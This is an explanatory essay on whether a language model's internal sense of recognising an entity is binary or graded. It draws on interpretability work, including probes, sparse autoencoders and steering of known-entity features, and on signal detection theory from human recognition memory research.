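# Is a language model's sense of knowing an entity binary or graded?

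## What it means for a language model to recognise a name

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns facts about many people, places, organisations and works. Although the model contains no list of the names in that text, its internal activity when it processes a name carries information about whether the name appeared in training. This information helps determine whether the model answers, declines or makes something up. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about whether the signal is binary or graded.

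In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka asks Bielik, a family of language models built for Polish, to say in one sentence who a given athlete is. Some of the athletes are famous, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Others are real but obscure players from the lower leagues, and the rest are invented, with Polish-sounding names like "Roman Lewandowicz". Researchers call all of them entities, meaning the named person, place, organisation or work that a question is about.

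Given any name, the model can answer truthfully, hallucinate, or abstain. A hallucination is a fluent but false answer, not counting fiction that the user asked for. Abstaining means declining for lack of knowledge, so refusing to explain how to build a bomb for safety reasons does not count. The model should abstain when asked about Lewandowicz, but abstaining would be a failure for Lewandowski. For the lower-league player, a true answer would be best, but abstaining would be acceptable. Real answers also mix truth and falsehood. Brzezinka reports that small models identify Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship title he never won.

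### From a name to a hidden state

Before a language model processes a name, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) gives the example of "Napoleon", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, receives as "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Bielik model and 50 in the largest. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it contains 1,536 numbers in the smallest Bielik model and 4,096 in the largest.

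Each layer has two working parts, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe by what they do with positions in the text. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position by itself. Both parts add to the hidden state and leave what was there in place, so that for token $i$ at layer $\ell$

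$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Attention looks only backwards. The last token of a name is therefore the only one of its tokens that can draw on all the others, and most research on familiar and unfamiliar names looks there or at the end of the question.

After the top layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one, and repeats the process. This procedure always produces a next token, even when the model lacks the relevant facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that training also requires the model to guess every time. The model produces "I don't know" the same way it produces any other text, and developers have to train it to do so at the right moments.

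### How a model recalls a fact

Recall means producing a particular stored fact about an entity when asked. The usual outline of how it happens comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which blocked parts of the computation and looked at which predictions got worse.

Suppose the text so far is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Early attention layers carry information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The early MLPs there respond to the combination and add information associated with it, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment. With this word order, enrichment cannot depend on which attribute the rest of the sentence requires, because the position of "Jordan" receives no information from later words. Next, the information that the required attribute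 is a sport passes from "plays the sport of" to the last position. Attention units in later layers then carry the matching attribute from "Jordan" to the last position.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, treats a property as a direction in the space of hidden states and its strength as the position of a slider. In the enrichment step, the slider for "Michael Jordan" multiplies a stored row of MLP weights that holds associations of different strengths, such as "basketball player" and "Chicago Bulls". At half strength, the layer adds half as much of each association, so the arithmetic allows degrees. But the MLP also contains an activation function, which suppresses stray responses and can produce something close to a switch. The architecture alone does not determine whether a trained model's response is graded or nearly binary.

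Later work keeps this outline but complicates it. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still treat it as the canonical picture, refined by evidence that several mechanisms at different positions contribute additively. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, argue that no single layer supplies a fact. An attribute usually needs several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts have at least one backup route through deeper layers. Models may also differ in where recall takes place. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) locates the same two sites, early layers at the name and later layers at the last token, in every language model it covers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) assigns a larger role to early attention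 layers in Qwen-based models than in the GPT family, and suggests that when a name is only one token long, some of the processing shifts to the next word. Anyone measuring recognition has to choose a token and a layer, and a poor choice could miss a signal that exists elsewhere.

The model processes an invented name in the same way. The early layers merge "Roman" with "Lewandowicz", and the model has no stored associations for the pair. It still has associations for each part, such as Polish, male, and perhaps footballer, since the name resembles Robert Lewandowski's. The later layers presumably retrieve one of these, and the model produces a plausible career for the invented man.

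### Reading and changing hidden states

Familiarity is how strongly a model's internal activity indicates that a name appeared in its training data, whether or not the model can state any facts about that name. Researchers can't see this by looking at the 4,096 numbers that represent the activity, so they use tools to measure it.

A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a property off hidden states. They gather hidden states for names whose status they know, say real and invented, and fit one weight to each number in the state. A simple probe computes

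$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the hidden state (or an average over a few layers), $\theta$ the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The output looks like a degree even when the training labels were a plain yes and no. A score of 0.6 may mean a half-familiar name, or only a probe that cannot tell. There is a further limit, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, stress: an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, and leaves open whether the model uses it.

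The single numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder gets round this by rewriting a hidden state as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, each $a_j$ gives the activity of feature $j$ on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes nearly all the $a_j$ to zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use this method to look for known-entity features, which are active on names the model can recall facts about and mostly inactive on others. Their type of autoencoder sets $a_j$ to zero below a learned threshold and leaves its value unchanged above it, so a feature can be entirely off but can vary in strength when it is on.

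Probes and autoencoders observe. Steering intervenes, by adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

with $\alpha$ setting the size of the push. If a push in the "known" direction makes a model describe Lewandowicz where it would otherwise have abstained, then that direction can influence the decision, which no probe could have established.

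Two statistics recur in this literature. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three real names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two invented names score 0.5 and 0.1, the real name scores higher in five of the six pairings and the AUROC is 0.83. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's $\rho$, measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (the same order). One of those orderings is often popularity, an outside estimate of how often each name appeared in training, usually based on Wikipedia page views. If a familiarity score ranks four athletes in order of popularity but swaps the top two, $\rho$ is 0.8.

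A binary signal and a graded signal can both rank every real name above every invented one, so a perfect AUROC for separating real from invented names is compatible with either. Rank correlation among the real names is a better test, since a binary signal that is on for all of them cannot order them.

### Familiar, recallable, correct

"The model knows Lewandowski" can mean that it recognises his name, that it can recall a given fact about him, or that what it says about him is correct. In practice, these do not always occur together.

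A model may recognise a lower-league player's name without being able to recall any fact about him. It may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time in at least one prompt that recreates the original passage. It counts the fact as known only if the model answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time, two in each direction. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) draws the line differently, and asks whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

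Recall does not guarantee a correct answer. The associations a model forms in training can be false, as Beckmann notes, and a model that recalls a false one will answer incorrectly. A model can also be right by luck, without recalling anything. If it has stored nothing about an obscure athlete with a Polish name, it can still guess that he is Polish and probably be right.

Gottesman and Geva measure a model's knowledge of an entity as a whole, rather than of one fact, by the fraction of common questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, a research model, scores 0.67 on twelve questions about George Washington. This measure is graded by definition, but the model's internal signal may not be. It could simply mark Washington's name as known, even though the model answers only two thirds of the questions correctly.

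### Three views of the signal

On the binary view, the internal signal effectively takes two values, known and unknown. This view comes mainly from Ferrando and colleagues, who describe a mechanism that detects whether the model can recall facts about an entity.

In the graded view, the signal varies by degrees with how much the model has learned about the entity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asks whether familiarity is "a bit or a quantity" and favours quantity.

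According to the two-stage view, a graded signal feeds a separate decision, which cuts it into answering or abstaining. The idea of a separate decision owes most to Anthropic, whose account of its Claude models has them decline by default unless a feature for known entities suppresses the default. (Psychologists have a similar choice to make between threshold and continuous models of human recognition memory.)

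Whether the signal is binary or graded matters for abstention when a model only half knows a name, such as the lower-league player's. If the signal is binary, it marks his name as either known or unknown, and training only has to connect "unknown" with declining to answer. If it is graded, developers have to choose a cutoff, and a stricter one will prevent some false answers but also withhold some true ones. If the cutoff is applied in a separate stage, they may be able to move it without changing what the model has learned about anyone.

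An error detector that measures a name's familiarity before the model starts writing could plausibly stop it from inventing a biography of Lewandowicz. It is much less clear that the detector could catch a false claim that Lewandowski won a particular title, since his name is about as familiar to a Polish model as a name can be. A graded signal might at least flag players of intermediate familiarity, provided its strength tracks how much the model can recall about them.

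Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models may have internal representations of their own capabilities, and Lindsey and colleagues write of primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let a model know the extent of its own knowledge. "Extent" implies degree, so a switch that only separates names the model can say something about from all others would support a weaker claim. A finely graded signal would not be enough either, because it might track only how often a name appeared in the training text, and a model can get most things wrong about a frequently mentioned name.

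## How to tell a threshold from a continuum

Psychologists have debated the same question about human memory. In a recognition test, a person studies a list of words, later sees them mixed with new words, and calls each one "old" or "new". Calling a studied word "old" is a hit, and calling an unstudied word "old" is a false alarm. Some psychologists hold that a studied word either triggers a memory or does not, while others hold that every word feels familiar to some degree and people say "old" when the feeling is strong enough. The equations behind both accounts also apply to language models if real names replace the studied words and invented names replace the unstudied ones. A hit is then a real name that the model treats as known, and a false alarm is an invented name that it treats as known.

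### Two equations and two curves

Signal detection theory is the graded account. It supposes that every name produces some amount of familiarity, that the amounts for real and invented names form two overlapping bell curves, and that a cutoff, the criterion, divides "known" from "unknown". In the simplest version, the two curves have the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is $d'$, and $c$ is the position of the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the centres. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then

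$$\text{hits} = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

A high-threshold model has no scale of familiarity. In the simplest form, which *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* describes, a person either detects an old item or has to guess, with no help from memory. New items always lead to a guess. If $p$ is the chance of detecting a real name and $g$ the chance of guessing "known", then

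$$\text{hits} = p + (1-p)g, \qquad \text{false alarms} = g$$

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* that a threshold model assumes there are no weak memories. Under that assumption, any feeling of being unsure is noise.

Suppose that $d' = 2$ and $p = 0.8$. Moving the criterion in one model and the guessing rate in the other gives these predictions:

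| False alarms | Hits if familiarity is continuous | Hits if there is a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 50% | 80% |
| 16% | 84% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 16%, the hit rates predicted by the two accounts differ by about one percentage point. A test with a thousand real names has a sampling error about that large, so it could not tell the accounts apart. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the predictions differ by 30 points. On the graded account, a cutoff strict enough to exclude nearly all invented names also excludes half of the real ones. On the threshold account, a stricter cutoff removes only guesses, so the real names the model detected are still accepted.

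The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves. The high-threshold model gives a straight line from $p$ on the left edge to the top right corner, while the continuous model gives a symmetrical bowed curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.92 for the continuous model and 0.90 for the threshold model, so a researcher who reports only the AUROC discards most of the information that could distinguish the two models.

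Psychologists get the whole curve from people by asking for confidence ratings. Brady and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Tim, who sees 1,000 old objects and 1,000 new ones. If only the strongest of six levels of memory counts as "old", he has 200 hits and 25 false alarms. Lowering the cutoff one level at a time gives 700 and 50, then 850 and 100, 900 and 500, and finally 950 and 750. Another participant, John, has 800 hits and 150 false alarms. If Tim answers at the cutoff that gives him 900 hits and 500 false alarms, every common formula ranks John's memory higher, even though Tim's entire curve lies above John's. Comparing two language models by how often each one describes real and invented athletes could rank them wrongly for the same reason, because one may answer more readily than the other.

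### What people's curves look like

Brady and colleagues report that curves for human long-term memory are generally bowed, which counts against a pure threshold. The curves are also steeper on the left than a symmetrical bow, so the equal-width version of signal detection theory fails too.

One repair is to let familiarity vary more among studied items than among new ones, since people learn some words better than others. Researchers check for this by converting hit and false-alarm rates to z-scores, using the inverse of $\Phi$, and plotting hits against false alarms. If familiarity varies equally in both groups, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1. If it varies more among studied items, the line is still straight but its slope is below 1. A high-threshold model gives a curve instead. In the example above, each step down the table raises the z-score for false alarms by 1, but it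 raises the threshold model's z-score for hits by 0.10 and then by 0.32.

The other repair is a dual-process model, which Yonelinas (2001) traces to his own work in 1994. Here familiarity is graded, but a person may also recollect an item, which means retrieving details of the occasion on which they met it. Recollection has a threshold. If it succeeds with probability $R$,

$$\text{hits} = R + (1-R)\,\Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

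Both repairs describe the curve accurately, according to *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007). With $R = 0.5$ and $d' = 1$, for example, the dual-process model predicts hit rates of 58%, 75% and 92% at the three false-alarm rates in the table, and a single unequal-width curve can stay within three percentage points of all three.

Psychologists have therefore looked for evidence beyond the curve. *Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which people try to pick the studied item out of four, then make a second choice in case the first was wrong. If memory is graded, the right item often ranks second when it doesn't rank first, so second choices are more accurate than chance. If memory has a high threshold, a wrong first choice means that detection failed, so the second choice is a guess. For single words,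 second choices became more accurate as first choices did. When people had to tell studied pairs from rearranged ones, second choices were close to chance.

The result for pairs may also apply to language models. A false claim that Lewandowski won a particular title resembles a rearranged pair, because the player and the title are both familiar and only their combination is wrong. A model's signal for a name could be graded even if its signal for a particular fact about the person had a threshold.

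Researchers still disagree about whether human recognition memory is graded or has a threshold. Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, tested consequences of the theory's basic assumptions and found strong support for them. McAdoo, Key and Gronlund, in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, call the evidence mixed and suggest that the kind of signal may change with circumstances. The pure high-threshold model has fared worst, at least for single items.

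Yonelinas and colleagues also point out that memory strength can vary freely above a threshold, so a threshold does not make memory all-or-none, as is commonly assumed. The activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature can also vary above its threshold. A feature could therefore be inactive on every invented name and still activate more strongly for Lewandowski than for a lower-league player, which would contradict the binary view even though the feature has a threshold.

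### What each view predicts for names

If the binary view is right, the scores of individual lower-league players should fall into two clusters, one near those of famous players and one near those of invented names. Within the upper cluster, differences in score should be noise, unrelated to how much the model has learned about each player. Raising the cutoff should exclude few additional real names until it reaches the upper cluster.

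If the sense of knowing is graded, scores should fill the space between the clusters, ordered by how much the model has learned about each entity. Tightening the cutoff by any amount should then exclude some real names, starting with those the model has learned least about.

The familiarity signal should look the same on the two-stage view as on the graded view. The ROC curve can't distinguish the two views because signal detection theory itself includes a cutoff. The two-stage view adds that a component after the graded signal responds abruptly, and that moving this component's cutoff changes how often the model answers without changing how names rank.

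### Where a threshold could sit

A sharp boundary between answering and abstaining shows that a threshold exists, but not where it is. It could be in storage, if training leaves nothing usable about a player until his name has appeared a minimum number of times. It could be in the internal signal, if the model stores facts by degrees but the mechanism that registers familiarity has only two outputs. It could also be in the decision to answer or abstain. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* makes a related point about people, noting that discrete-state models allow evidence from memory to be continuous before it is reduced to a few mental states.

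A strict test can also make storage appear to have a threshold. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on sentences they had never seen. He measured familiarity by the loss, which is lower when a model finds a text more probable. After one exposure, almost all the models were very accurate at giving the studied sentence a lower loss than an unseen one, even when the two differed by a single synonym. Yet none came close to reliably completing the sentences from their first halves. After three exposures, most could. The completion test alone would suggest that memory appears somewhere between the first and third exposures, even though a good deal of it is already detectable from the loss after one.

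In human memory research, some critics of the dual-process model argued that its flattened curves arise because learning sometimes fails completely. Yonelinas and colleagues replied that such failures still amount to a threshold. Where the threshold arises matters more for a language model, because moving a cutoff cannot supply facts that were never stored.

To locate a threshold, an experimenter would have to measure three things for the same names: how many facts the model can produce under the most helpful prompts, how strong the internal signal is, and how often the model answers. If the first two rise smoothly and the third jumps, the threshold is in the decision to answer.

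### How measurements mislead

Several ordinary choices can make a graded signal look binary.

- Testing only famous and invented names leaves out the cases on which the views disagree.
- A weak response to an obscure name can fall below a sparse autoencoder's threshold and disappear. Choosing features because they separate known from unknown names, as Ferrando and colleagues do, favours switch-like ones.
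- Probe scores bunch up near 1. Weighted sums of 5 and 10 come out as 0.993 and 0.99995, so a name with twice the evidence gets practically the same score. Using the sum itself avoids this.
- A group of "real" names may include some that the model never met. In studies of people, as *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* notes, including forgotten items can flatten the ROC curve, which makes graded memory look thresholded.

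Other choices can make a binary signal look graded, most commonly averaging over many names. If the signal is on for 70% of the players in a popularity band, the band's average is 0.7, and the averages can rise smoothly across bands even though no single player has an intermediate value. Noisy labels have a similar effect. Wikipedia page views are an imperfect guide to what was in the training text, so a signal that jumps at a certain level of exposure looks like a gentle slope when plotted against page views.

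A near-perfect AUROC between extreme groups does not show whether the signal is graded or binary for entities in the middle. Suppose, for example, that a familiarity score averages 6 for famous athletes and 0 for invented ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC between them is above 0.9999. If the signal is graded, lower-league players might cluster around 3. If it is binary, half of them might score around 6 and half around 0. Both cases give the same AUROC for famous against invented athletes, which leaves out lower-league players, and the same lower-league average of 3. A histogram of individual lower-league scores would distinguish them, with one hump in the graded case and two in the binary one. The AUROC for lower-league against invented players would also differ, at 0.98 in the graded case and 0.75 in the binary one.

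Measurement noise can make a switch look graded. If a true switch has the value 2 for every real name and 0 for every invented one, adding bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces exactly the continuous model with $d' = 2$, including its bowed ROC curve. A bowed ROC curve therefore can't establish that the underlying signal is graded. A better test is whether the differences among real names repeat. An experimenter can put the same name into many different sentences and average the scores, which reduces the noise without mixing different names together. If Lewandowski still scores above a lower-league player, and the order follows how much the model has learned about each, a two-valued signal is unlikely to explain the result.

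### Curves fitted to language models

Two lines of work have applied this kind of analysis to language models, though neither measures familiarity with names learned in training.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions. The signal was the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, and the two groups were right and wrong answers. Plotted in z-scores, the curves were nearly straight, with $R^2$ of at least 0.988 (1 would be a perfect line). On the main set of questions, the slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3. A slope above 1 means that confidence varies more among wrong answers than among right ones.

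Cacioli takes the straight lines as support for signal detection theory. They are evidence against a pure high-threshold model, since a straight line through that model's three z-scored points in the example above has an $R^2$ of only 0.92. But in the dual-process example, where half of the items pass a threshold, a line through the points at the same three false-alarm rates has an $R^2$ of 0.98. A nearly straight line is therefore weak evidence against a mixture of graded and thresholded signals, and Cacioli did not fit a threshold model for comparison.

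The slopes are not robust. An earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), reported slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for three of the same models. Its automatic scoring later turned out to have missed many correct answers, 53% of them for one model, but correcting the labels changed the slopes only a little. Most of the difference between the two papers' slopes probably comes from how they group confidence. The earlier paper uses twenty bins of equal width, while the later one uses eight bins of roughly equal size.

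The earlier paper also tried to move the cutoff directly, as a test of the two-stage view would need to do. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, shifted the cutoff but also changed the answers and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Telling the models to be cautious worked poorly too. Llama 3 Instruct refused 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%, but the measured cutoff hardly moved, and confidence separated right from wrong slightly less well. These figures are provisional because of the scoring errors, but they suggest that asking for caution may disturb the signal as well as the decision.

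Cao, Schooler and Zafarani come closer to the original recognition test in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave GPT-4.1 a list of made-up objects and locations in its prompt, then asked whether particular pairs had been on it. Half of the test pairs recombined objects and locations from the list. For each pair, they computed the log ratio of the model's probabilities for "old" and "new", which is zero at the cutoff.

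When each object and each location appeared in only one studied pair, the model accepted 17% of the recombined pairs. When each appeared in twenty, it accepted 53%, while still accepting at least 97% of the studied pairs. The average score of the recombined pairs rose from about −4.7 to 0. Cao and colleagues also plotted the individual scores, which spread out and shifted toward the cutoff as the number of pairings grew, rather than splitting into firm acceptances and firm rejections, which could also average 0. A graded signal with a fixed cutoff would behave this way, at least for material in the prompt. The model accepted more false combinations as their parts became more familiar, and we would expect the same error if it judges a claim about a famous player by how well it knows the name.

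## The case for a binary signal

The best evidence for the binary view comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who found features in three language models that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a name. One feature is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another is active on "20 Angry Men", which is not a film. When the researchers added the feature for unknown names to a model's hidden states, the model declined to answer a question about where the basketball player LeBron James was born.

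These results suggest that the model sorts each name into known or unknown, and that the outcome determines whether it retrieves facts or abstains. Ferrando and colleagues describe this mechanism as having two outcomes, and their experiments are the strongest support for it, though they never argue that nothing lies between known and unknown.

### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, open models from Google with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to collect several attributes each for 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. The models had to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

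The researchers then looked at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active on the last token of each name. They gave each feature $j$ a separation score,

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities in the group on which the feature's activity is above zero. A feature that is active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown-entity features, which are active on names the model can't recall facts about.

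A high score on players alone might only mean that the feature responds to basketball stars. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. Under this rule, a feature that scores 0.5 on every type beats one that scores 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

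In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers, and Llama showed a similar pattern. This fits the usual account of recall, since the model would have the signal before its later layers retrieve the requested attribute.

### How general the features are

The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Both words in that title are real, so the feature can't be responding only to strange spellings. Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features just track how predictable each token is, since the last word of a famous title is easy to guess. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the token's probability was below 0.07 in all three models.

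A further check used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The known-entity feature should be inactive on these titles, and the unknown-entity feature should be active.

| Share of new titles on which the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

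The results go in the expected direction in every model, but less consistently than a single switch would produce. If the two features were opposite outputs of one switch, exactly one would be active on each title. In Gemma 2 2B, neither was active on at least 41% of the titles. Some of the misses may be due to the titles, because a new song can share its name with an old one or use a common phrase, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have been in the training data.

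### Changing the features

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features influence the model's behavior by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted abstentions by searching for typical phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information.

Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name and the tokens that close the question raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Adding the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly, but it could still produce a hallucination. For example, the model normally abstained when asked for the birth date of a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with the known-entity feature added, it described him as a baseball player and gave a date. Because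 any large addition might disturb a model, the researchers also tested ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength for comparison.

In another experiment, they edited every weight matrix that writes to the hidden states so that none could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature. The model then abstained much less often. This is stronger evidence than the steering result, because it doesn't depend on pushing the hidden states unusually far. It suggests that the model normally uses something in that direction when it abstains.

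The results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama were similar but weaker, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce abstention at all. Steering also had modest effects on a model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with either feature shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but only slightly for the known-entity feature.

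The autoencoders were trained on the base models, which had no chat training, yet their features affected abstention in the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism for recognising entities. If so, training a model to abstain partly means connecting abstention to a signal the model already has. Anthropic gives a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress a default tendency to abstain.

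### A gate on recall

Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible way for the features to affect recall. Two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B extract attributes associated with a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote tokens such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to a name when the entity is known.

Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the entity's name even for known entities, while adding the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. When a head attends less to a name, it carries less of what the model associates with that name to the position where the answer begins, so the features may act as a gate on that information.

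The researchers compared these changes in attention with those from ten random features, using 100 prompts and a weaker push than in the abstention experiment. The known-entity feature increased attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature reduced it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the feature with the second-best separation score reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten. The feature that best separates the two groups evidently does not always have the most influence. Attention weights vary continuously, so a gate on attention could also be partly open.

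Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for signs of certainty about a particular answer, which is different from recognising an entity. They removed the questions on which the chat models abstained, then searched for features whose average strength differed between right and wrong answers. They measured the features at a token after the whole question, just before the answer began. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

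The strongest version of the binary view combines these findings. It holds that recognition switches access to stored facts on or off, while separate features represent how certain the model is of a particular answer. A lower-league footballer would then be either known or unknown, but if he were known, the model could still be more or less sure of his birthplace. Hedging about half-known players would therefore not be evidence against a binary signal.

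### The missing middle

However, the experiments left out the entities that could test whether the signal is binary. Ferrando and colleagues discarded any entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right, counting it as neither known nor unknown. For cities, the attributes were country, population, elevation and coordinates. The data therefore excluded any city for which the model got only the country right, though such a city could reasonably be called half-known.

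Discarding the borderline cases was sensible because it makes the labels cleaner. A model can guess one attribute by luck, or know an entity well and fail on the particular attributes in the database. The researchers wanted a reasonable separation between the groups and acknowledge that some labels will still be wrong. But without the borderline cases, the data can't show that the signal is binary.

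The separation score also hides differences in strength, because it only counts whether a feature is above zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 20 on Robert Lewandowski, 5 on a less famous player the model also knows, and 0 on an invented one. It gets the same score as a feature with strengths of 20, 20 and 0. Ferrando and colleagues describe their method for finding entity features as one for binary features, and their method for finding wrong-answer features as one for continuous features. They chose the binary method before they had any evidence about whether the signal was binary or graded.

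The autoencoder's learned threshold can also create the appearance of a switch. Its activation function, called JumpReLU, is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the feature's score before the threshold and $\theta$ is the threshold. As $z$ passes $\theta$, the output jumps from zero to $\theta$. This jump belongs to the autoencoder, a tool that researchers trained separately. The model's own hidden state can change smoothly on both sides of it.

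The graded signal in the earlier example averages 6 for famous athletes, 3 for lower-league players and 0 for invented names, with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a threshold of 4 is active on 98% of the famous athletes and almost none of the invented names, for a separation score of 0.98. A feature with a threshold of 2 gets the same score because it is active on nearly all of the famous athletes and 2% of the invented names. But the first feature is active on only 16% of lower-league players, and the second on 84%. Both features look binary even though the signal behind them is continuous, and they give different results for most lower-league players.

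High separation scores don't show that the signal is graded, since a binary signal would also produce them. To distinguish the two, someone would have to plot the features' strengths before the threshold is applied, including for the entities with one right attribute.

### How strong the features are in ordinary use

Ferrando and colleagues give no such plot for the entity features. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, for the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature's score before the threshold was applied had a median of 4.8. The middle half lay between 1.5 and 8.5, and the full range ran from −8 to 31.7.

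That is a wide spread for names that all have the same label. If the signal is binary, the spread has to be noise, but if it is graded, some of the spread should reflect how little the model has learned about each entity. Che and Li didn't test this. Their percentiles show no obvious gap, although percentiles alone could hide one.

Known and unknown entities also overlap more than a switch would suggest. On 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had held out, the known-entity feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature with 0.745. In a separate set of 148 matched pairs, known and unknown entities differed on average by 1.62 standard deviations on the first feature and 0.93 on the second. Two bell curves of equal width with centres that far apart would give the same AUROCs, so the features behave much like the overlapping curves of signal detection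 theory. A very noisy switch would look the same. The overlap appears even though the labels exclude half-known entities, which should be the hardest to classify.

The same paper gives reasons to be careful about the steering results. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself. Che and Li calculate that this raises the unknown-entity feature to a typical value of about 118, nearly four times the highest value they observed without steering. A change that large could make the model abstain through mechanisms it never normally uses.

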